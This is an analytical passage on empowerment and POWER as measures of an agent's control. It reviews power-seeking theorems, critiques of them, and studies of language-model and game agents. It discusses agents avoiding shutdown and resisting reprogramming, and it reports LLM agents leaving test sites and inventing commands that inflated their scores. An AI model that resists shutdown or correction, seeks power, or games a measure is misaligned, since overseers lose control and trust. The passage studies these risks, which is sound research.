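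In another pair of graphs, the agent passes through one of two intermediate states on its way to one of two final states. In one graph its first choice determines the final state, while in the other it can choose again at the intermediate state. Empowerment is 1 bit in both graphs at every horizon, although the agent has more control over its path when it can choose twice. If γ is 0.5 and the agent stays in the final state once it gets there, POWER is 0.62 with one choice and 0.67 with two.

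Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a version of empowerment that counts whole paths might handle such cases. It does here, because one graph has two possible paths (1 bit) and the other has four (2 bits).

When an agent has its own discount factor γ, POWER uses it and so avoids the arbitrary horizon that Turner and colleagues object to. A designer who wanted to use POWER to guide an agent without a goal would have to choose both γ and the distribution of reward functions. POWER can also be nearly equal across states. If the agent can step back and forth between two states and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the POWER of neighboring cells in a room differs by at most 0.01.

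Turner and colleagues describe a case in which POWER gives a surprising answer. In each of two states, an agent has an astronomical number of possible actions. In the left state, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. In the right state, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. The right state has higher POWER, 0.75 compared with 0.67, but an agent that experiments at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions. The agent "could" take them only as someone "could" win the lottery by naming the right numbers. Turner and colleagues propose scoring states by the best policy the agent actually knows, which lowers the right state's score to 0.5.

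Exact empowerment is also higher on the right, at 1.58 bits compared with 1 bit on the left. The sampled estimate from the block world would almost certainly count two outcomes on the left and one on the right, so it would score the left higher.

### Giving up options to reach a goal

What the agents do with their options matters more than these disagreements between the scores. An empowerment maximizer stays forever in the hub, which has four doors to sealed rooms. POWER also rates the hub highest, at 5/6 (about 0.83), against 0.5 for each sealed room.

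An agent with a goal, however, goes wherever the reward is highest. If the rewards are independent and uniform, the hub is the best place for only one goal in five. For the other four, the agent goes through a door on its first move, at any discount factor, and gives up its other options to get the highest reward.

An agent that greedily maximized POWER would stay in the hub too. The idling therefore comes from making control the agent's final goal, and replacing empowerment with a better measure of control wouldn't prevent it.

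Turner and colleagues mention a robot idling in the center of a room, which is also where the empowerment maximizer preferred to be in the four-room arena. In their theory, robots that maximize average reward tend not to stay there, although they may pass through. If each of a room's 25 cells has a reward drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, the center is the best cell for only 4 percent of goals.

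Seeking POWER can even be a mistake for most goals. In another of Turner and colleagues' graphs, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 0.75, and going northeast leads to one with 0.67. An agent that goes north can still settle anywhere it could have settled by going northeast. But when rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, going north is optimal with a probability of only one third, because it is a detour for most goals. An empowerment maximizer with a long enough horizon would always go north.

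Agents with goals can still be harmful. A goal that nothing fully satisfies, such as making as many paperclips as possible, could keep an agent gathering resources indefinitely. The agent could also do more harm by using those resources than an empowerment maximizer would by idling.

### Switching the agent off

Turner and colleagues usually represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave. Suppose shutdown is one of ten permanent end states, with rewards drawn independently from the same uniform distribution. Shutdown is then best for 10 percent of goals, and the agent avoids it under the other 90 percent. In a game with thousands of other places to settle, the share of goals that favor shutdown is tiny. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximizing average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

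An empowerment maximizer avoids permanent shutdown whenever some alternative offers at least two distinguishable outcomes, because shutdown scores zero. A designer can make an ordinary agent accept shutdown by giving that state a high enough reward. This doesn't work for a pure empowerment maximizer because its objective consists only of empowerment.

The designer can still influence it through the horizon. A shutdown more than n steps away doesn't affect the score, which is also why the block-world agent was slow to react to lava. A temporary shutdown lowers empowerment less than a permanent one. On an open grid with a five-step horizon, a shutdown for the first three steps lowers the agent's empowerment from 5.93 bits to 3.70, because it has only two steps left to move. The agent still has a reason to avoid the shutdown, but a much longer horizon would make the loss small.

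The two kinds of agent also differ in their reasons to resist being reprogrammed. Protecting one's current goals is a standard example of instrumental convergence, because an agent that wants paperclips can expect fewer of them if somebody changes its goal. A greedy empowerment maximizer lacks this reason. Its score depends on what it could do in the next state, and a new goal doesn't change that if the agent's body and available actions stay the same. An agent that maximizes the long-run sum of its empowerment would have a reason to resist, since its reprogrammed self might enter states with little empowerment, such as a sealed room.

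Beyond shutdown, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They caution that trained agents are rarely optimal and that agents in real tasks often can't observe the full state, and they don't claim to have proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

### Do all long-term planners become empowerment maximizers?

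If instrumental convergence means that almost every long-term goal requires the same preparations, then selfish agents with different goals should all act at first as if they were maximizing their own empowerment, and differ only late in their plans. On this view, designers might not need to teach an AI the details of human values. They could have it maximize people's empowerment instead of its own, and people could use the resulting freedom however they liked.

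The convergence is plausible for early behavior in a large world. A mathematician and a shipping company can both use money, so someone who doesn't know their plans can still predict that they will want it. But agents converge on keeping options open only while those options are useful to them, so convergence isn't guaranteed even for very patient agents. In the hub, for four in five goals, the agent enters a sealed room immediately, however little it discounts the future.

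The proposal to maximize people's empowerment has an even more direct problem, because people often want to use up their options. Somebody who boards a submarine has fewer choices until it surfaces. A pilot landing a spacecraft gives up the ability to fly in any direction, so a copilot that maximized the pilot's options would hover instead. Such an AI would have reason to get people to save money, but no reason to let them spend it. It might even try to change them into people who wanted only more power, since their original goals aren't part of what it maximizes.

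A defender of the proposal can reply that many choices that seem to use up options exchange them for other options. A trip with friends uses money but strengthens friendships, which also provide options. Empowerment could then stand in for people's long-term interests, while the AI learned their short-term wishes separately. This is a reasonable way to use empowerment, but the AI would again need to know something about what people value.

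Another objection is that empowerment counts control that a person lacks the information to use. Suppose the AI forces a person to type at a machine that scrambles each message and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every message leads to a different universe, so the person has enormous empowerment. But they can't predict which message will produce a good universe, so they can't use this control for any purpose. An AI that maximized its own empowerment would have the same flaw even with a perfect model of the machine. It could predict every result, but it would have no reason to prefer one over another.

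### Can an agent with a reward also seek power for its own sake?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that power-seeking can be intrinsic even in an agent that maximizes reward. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world it might be in and plans perfectly given its uncertainty, which no computer could do. A variant, Self-AIXI, learns by predicting its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan.

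Their argument has four steps:

1. They give Self-AIXI a penalty for the gap between its current behavior and optimal behavior. The original Self-AIXI objective is the special case in which this penalty has no weight.
2. They write variational empowerment, the learned lower bound that Mohamed and Rezende used, as mutual information minus this gap.
3. They cite an earlier proof that Self-AIXI eventually earns as much reward as AIXI, and infer that the gap shrinks to zero.
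4. They conclude that an agent improving its behavior also maximizes its empowerment, and that it will therefore seek power for its own sake.

The algebra in the second step follows if one accepts the definitions. But those definitions require the optimal policy's action probabilities to also serve as the probabilities of guessing past actions from their results, which is an interpretation. The third step's inference is also doubtful, because two agents can earn the same reward while behaving differently.

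The last step has a more basic problem. A variational bound can rise because the agent has moved to a place where it has more control, or because the estimate of its control has become more accurate. Closing the gap only makes the estimate more accurate. An agent in a sealed room can close the gap completely by correctly estimating its empowerment as zero. Nothing in the derivation makes the agent leave the room or look for a better one.

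The mutual information in Hayashi and Takahashi's formula also depends on the optimal policy, so it can be zero no matter how many alternatives the agent has. This makes it closer to effective empowerment than to the capacity that an empowerment maximizer seeks. They define the agent's history to include its past actions. Taken literally, this definition has the same effect as a sensor that records every action, which gives all states the same maximum empowerment.

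To support their conclusion, Hayashi and Takahashi describe an agent choosing between a region with many actions that it only partly understands and a region with fewer actions and less information. Both regions give the same short-term reward. Hayashi and Takahashi expect a purely reward-driven agent to be indifferent and an empowerment-seeking one to choose the region where it has more control. But a reward-driven agent that plans far ahead would also value the extra options. And an empowerment maximizer may avoid a region it only partly understands, as it did in the ice and lava world.

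They present their results as mainly conceptual and ran no experiments. Even if the derivation worked, the agent would eventually earn the same reward as AIXI, so it would be hard to tell from its eventual performance whether it sought power as a means or as an end. Power-seeking can be intrinsic, but the clearest examples are agents that researchers have programmed to maximize only empowerment.

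### Critiques of the theorems

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power helps with many goals but doubts that this makes AI likely to disempower humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he separates three easily confused claims: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that many agents would pursue it, and, the strongest, that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He says that money would help with many of his own goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

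This objection has little force against a pure empowerment maximizer. The agent has no other values to hold it back, so it will pursue whatever would help it, provided it can see the benefit within its horizon. If empowerment is only a bonus added to some other task, the agent may not pursue everything that would help it.

Thorstad also argues that counting permutations reveals little about how a particular agent will behave. His example is a person who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Training and moral learning make some goals much more likely than others. This seriously limits what the theorems can predict about AI systems. The objection doesn't apply to an empowerment maximizer, because its behavior follows from its own objective without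 any assumption about which goals it might have had.

Thorstad's "Dreamland" example applies to both kinds of agent. Suppose a designer replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent might, for example, count sheep. The agent can move from any of these states to any other but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most goals favor entering it. Either designers can make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or sophisticated agents will see that Dreamland's states are all much alike. In the second case, Thorstad argues, counting states was never a good way to predict whether agents would avoid shutdown.

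An empowerment maximizer would value Dreamland, because it values distinguishable states whether or not they matter. A network of 1,000 states gives 9.97 bits of empowerment, and it would attract the agent much as the useless switch with 100 settings does. But the agent would go in only if it had to move. If it could wait outside and had a horizon of at least two steps, it would stay at the entrance, as it does in the hub, because from there it could reach both the Dreamland states and states elsewhere. Once inside, it might also have a reason to interfere with people who could disrupt the network, if it had the means.

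Thorstad's complaint that the theorems support the wrong conclusion also applies to empowerment. The theorems concern shutdown and keeping options open, and he thinks concluding that agents would disempower humanity takes a further argument. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. The empowerment experiments don't settle this. An unpredictable neighbor lowers an agent's empowerment, but a responsive one can raise it if the agent senses the response. There is also a ceiling on useful possessions, so an agent that wants options doesn't necessarily want to acquire everything.

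Thorstad raises three further problems in an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI. They also model agents clever enough to overpower humanity in ways that he considers too simple even for human thought. And they leave out moral understanding and motivation, although existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgments.

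The point about designers is relevant to how likely anyone is to build a powerful agent whose only goal is empowerment. Researchers have deliberately built small ones, but a company would be more likely to use empowerment as one part of a larger objective. The point about simple models is a good reason not to extrapolate directly from a dot on a grid to a highly capable system. But moral understanding wouldn't restrain a pure empowerment maximizer. Such an agent could predict exactly what people would condemn, but this would change its behavior only if their reactions affected its options.

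Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence but also finds limits to it. He objects that earlier theorems rely on specific assumptions, such as rewards that add up over time, and defends a more general version for agents that maximize expected utility. He then proves that no notion of power that is useful for most goals can rank every pair of options, so someone who doesn't know the agent's goal will sometimes be unable to predict its choice.

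The choice between two reliable actions and four noisy ones shows how this can happen. If exactly one of the four outcomes is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing, the noisy place is better, as it was for the agent with one attempt at a task. If the rewards are instead independent and uniform, the reliable place is slightly better, with an expected reward of 0.67 compared with 0.65. Neither way of drawing goals favors any outcome in advance, but they rank the places differently. An empowerment maximizer always chooses the reliable place, so it is easier to predict than an agent with an unknown goal.

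Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict behavior better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would be well placed to achieve almost any goal, so the details of its goal would matter less. Its position would also have the highest possible empowerment, as long as the agent could observe the outcomes within its horizon. An empowerment maximizer would then compete for the same position as an agent with a goal, even though it would have no use for the power.

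## Empowerment measured in game players and language-model agents

Many of the simulated agents that maximized empowerment had plenty of options but did little with them. In studies of game players and language models, those with more empowerment usually accomplished more, but almost none of these players and models had empowerment as a goal.

### Estimating empowerment from text

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose actions, such as clicking a link or filling in a form. Song and colleagues wanted to evaluate such agents without writing a separate test for every skill. They conjectured that agents with higher effective empowerment would earn more reward on average across many tasks.

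Counting outcomes works badly with text, because two descriptions of the same state, such as "the agent is at x=2, y=1" and "the agent stands at 2,1", get counted as different states. The program EELMA instead turns each observation and action into a short list of numbers, so that descriptions with the same meaning end up close together. It then trains networks to recognize which later observation actually followed, once from the current observation alone and once from the observation and the action together. The empowerment estimate is the average improvement from knowing the action, which is about zero if the action makes no difference.

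Song and colleagues compared EELMA's estimates with directly calculated empowerment in a small grid with movable boxes and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The rank correlation across states was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means both methods ranked the states in the same order. In the puzzle, states with the disks spread over several rods scored higher than states with all the disks on one rod. Legal moves scored higher than illegal ones, which change nothing.

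They then varied the agents, and empowerment and average reward generally rose and fell together:

- When the agents no longer had instructions to reason step by step before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle.
- Letting the agent see its last three responses raised empowerment in the puzzle from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.
- GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than cheaper models such as GPT-4o-mini. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 scored higher than smaller ones, but size had no such clear effect for Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2.

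### Websites and customer service

The more realistic tests used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. Song and colleagues ran four models on a code-hosting site, a forum, an online shop and the shop's administration pages. Empowerment and reward had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 on every site except the online shop.

In these figures, an agent earns less reward the more steps it takes. On the forum, OpenAI's o3 completed 17 percent of its tasks, GPT-4o 14 percent and GPT-4o-mini 5 percent. Yet o3 had the least empowerment, at 0.39 bits, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.71 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o earned the most reward because its successful runs took about 14 steps on average, while o3's took about 20. Empowerment therefore seems to reflect speed as well as the ability to finish a task.

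In the shop, empowerment and reward were unrelated. GPT-4o had the most empowerment but completed the fewest tasks of the three OpenAI models. Song and colleagues suggest that the hard part was reasoning about prices, which control over web pages doesn't help with. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation between empowerment and reward was only 0.39, though this was higher than the 0.16 for the best simpler measure, the variety of states visited.

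Some agents scored high on empowerment by controlling things unrelated to their task. In 43 of its 106 forum runs, Qwen2.5 left the test site for outside pages, often the real Reddit. It did badly on the tasks, but its empowerment was about as high as that of o3 and GPT-4o-mini.

Something similar happened in τ-bench, a customer-service test in which agents call software tools. In its airline tasks, three sizes of Qwen2.5 had 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits of empowerment, and their rewards ranked in the same order. In its retail tasks, where all three models passed only 3 to 7 percent of the time, the smaller models had more empowerment because they made up invalid commands, and different commands produced different error messages. Nobody had trained these models to seek empowerment, so they raised their scores by accident.

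### Typing in a password

Song and colleagues also changed the shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on another page and log in. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, and in none of 20 runs when it couldn't. GPT-4o-mini never succeeded.

Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The estimate can be negative, although true mutual information can't. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because a correct username gives no access without the password. The test gave no reward for logging in, so the measure detected a gain in access that the ordinary score didn't include. Song and colleagues suggest using it to monitor agents for such gains without listing them in advance.

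The researchers chose the login actions for this comparison rather than ranking every action, so other actions may score higher. The agent also needed to log in to do its tasks, which makes the result poor evidence of power-seeking. An agent that maximized its own empowerment would have a reason to log in even without a task, if the pages behind the login increased what it could control within its horizon.

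### People at play

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) studied 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to discover up to 720 others. The game has no external rewards. Brändle and colleagues call an element more empowering if it can directly help create more new elements. "Human" leads to 83 others, while "alien" leads only to "UFO".

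Players don't know the game's rules in advance, so the researchers trained neural networks to use word meanings to predict which combinations would work and what they would produce. Predicted empowerment influenced players' choices more (a regression weight of 0.38) than a preference for elements they had rarely used (0.22). Players were also more likely to continue after discovering empowering elements.

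Part of this could be a preference for combinations that are likely to work. When Brändle and colleagues compared each choice only with alternatives that would have had the same result, success or failure, empowerment still had an effect, but its weight was only 0.08. That test used the game's true rules rather than the networks' predictions, so the two weights aren't directly comparable.

The effect disappeared in a smaller version of the game with scrambled pictures and made-up names. Without knowing what the elements were, people couldn't guess what they might lead to.

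The researchers also simulated a player that knew the game's true rules and favored combinations with high empowerment. Over 200 turns, it discovered more elements than people did. Maximizing something like empowerment worked well here, but the game is unusually favorable to it. Players keep every element, so using one option never closes off another, unlike entering a sealed room. The simulated player also never repeated a combination, so it couldn't idle. And it gained options by discovering elements, so its objective was close to the researchers' measure of success.

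The 2025 paper *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* applies a similar measure to language models playing the same game. The measure raises an element's value when the element helps create something new and lowers it slightly after a failure. The value is therefore partly a record of past success, so some correlation with success would be unsurprising.

### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

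In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), Lidayan, Du and colleagues had 26 children and 24 adults play a modified version of the survival game Crafter for up to 20 minutes, without giving them a goal. They also trained agents to seek novelty, seek a variety of states, or stay alive and unlock the game's achievements. None of the agents was rewarded for empowerment.

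People who had more empowerment unlocked more achievements, as did people who passed through a wider variety of states, but information gain showed no such correlation. The variety of states rose quickly and then leveled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may be the better guide early in exploration and empowerment later.

The link between empowerment and achievements is partly built into the calculation. The program estimated one-step empowerment from each player's own experience and added it up over all states. It treated an untried action as having a random result, so trying a single action with a consistent result could raise a state's estimated empowerment to almost 1 bit. The total therefore grew as players reached new states and tried actions in them, which they also had to do to unlock achievements. This total describes how much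 of the game a player has learned to control, whereas a greedy empowerment maximizer tries to raise the empowerment of the state it is in.

The players also set goals for themselves. Children often talked while they played, saying things like "I need meat!" Among the ten children who talked enough to analyze, those who expressed goals in a larger share of their remarks unlocked more achievements (correlation 0.8). The sample is tiny, and Lidayan and colleagues call the finding preliminary, but it suggests that people's empowerment in the game may be a by-product of pursuing goals.

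### How a measure can part from success

The human and language-model studies show that competence and empowerment are often correlated. They don't show what an agent would do if empowerment were its objective, because an agent that maximizes a score can behave in ways that ordinary agents rarely do.

Suppose a shop's website has eight product pages, and each customer asks an agent to open one of them, chosen at random. A failed click opens one of the eight at random. The site also has a search box, and searching for nonsense brings up a page that repeats the search term and reports no results.

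| What the agent does | Control it exercises (bits) | Opens the requested page |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks that never work | 0 | 12.5% |
| Clicks that work half the time | 0.78 | 56% |
| Clicks that always work | 3.00 | 100% |
| Searches for one of 1,000 nonsense words | 9.97 | 0% |

Empowerment correctly ranks the three agents that click, so a test of only those three would show a perfect rank correlation. But an agent trained to maximize the empowerment score would choose the nonsense searches, for the same reason that an agent with a notebook would fill it with random letters. The search results resemble the error messages in τ-bench, except that this agent would produce them deliberately.

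The clicking agents vary their actions only because customers ask for different pages. If every customer wanted the same page, the most reliable agent would always open it, and its effective empowerment would be zero. The score therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as the agent's skill.

Song and colleagues support their conjecture with a theorem that relies on a similar link between goals and actions. It assumes that goals are spread evenly over the states, that every state remains reachable, and that the agent favors actions that serve its current goal. Under these assumptions, the agent's actions can't in the long run carry more information about future states than about its goal, which sets a minimum for its average reward. The theorem doesn't cover an agent with no goal. The theorem's definition of reward also includes a bonus for randomness in the agent's actions, so the guarantee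 is weaker than it appears.

The study also measures effective empowerment, while many of the idling agents maximized potential empowerment. The correlations therefore aren't evidence for seeking potential empowerment.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* provides some theoretical support for that. It proves that in worlds with a finite number of states, high potential empowerment guarantees a minimum benefit when the agent adapts to an unknown task, as long as the distribution of possible rewards favors no direction. If the distribution favors some directions, a highly empowered state may provide no benefit.

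In continuous worlds, empowerment can be unlimited while its benefit is close to zero. For example, a robot might be able to choose among a million distinguishable positions within one millimeter, but if reward changes gradually with position, they all yield almost the same reward. Garg and colleagues therefore add noise to the actions in their estimator, so that skills with nearly identical paths no longer count as fully distinct.

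### A system trained on its own empowerment

The largest direct test so far is the Crafter agent that Ji and colleagues described in October 2026. It trained for two billion game steps, and its only rewards were its own estimated empowerment and the related reward for learning skills. It learned to gather materials, make tools and survive, so maximizing empowerment can produce nontrivial behavior even in a complicated world.

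But Ji and colleagues prevented some trivial behavior in advance. In Crafter, they counted only the inventory as an outcome because control over health, hunger and thirst would include useless skills such as lowering the agent's own health. With the simulated ant, they tried counting all 42 measurements of the ant and a ball, and one version of their program then reached high mutual information through tiny, meaningless movements. For this reason, they also judged their agents by external standards, such as achievements in Crafter and the distance to the ball.

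In Ji and colleagues' experiments with the skill reward, too, the agent that unlocked the most achievements was not the one trained most faithfully on empowerment. The reward gives a valid lower bound on empowerment only if it includes a term that discourages exploration. When they left the term out, the agent unlocked more than nine achievements, but the program was no longer estimating empowerment. When they included it from the start, the agent learned far fewer. Phasing it in gradually produced the highest empowerment estimate and seven or eight achievements.

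This is a large experiment for empowerment research, but its neural networks are far smaller than a language model. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) also trains an agent on its own empowerment before giving it a task, but only in a small grid world.

No published study appears to have trained a language model to maximize its own empowerment over later states. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) instead uses the user's empowerment to train a coding assistant, which learns to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the important design decisions to the person. Song and colleagues consider empowerment a promising training objective for language-model agents but warn that optimizing for it could encourage agents to game the measure or explore unsafely.
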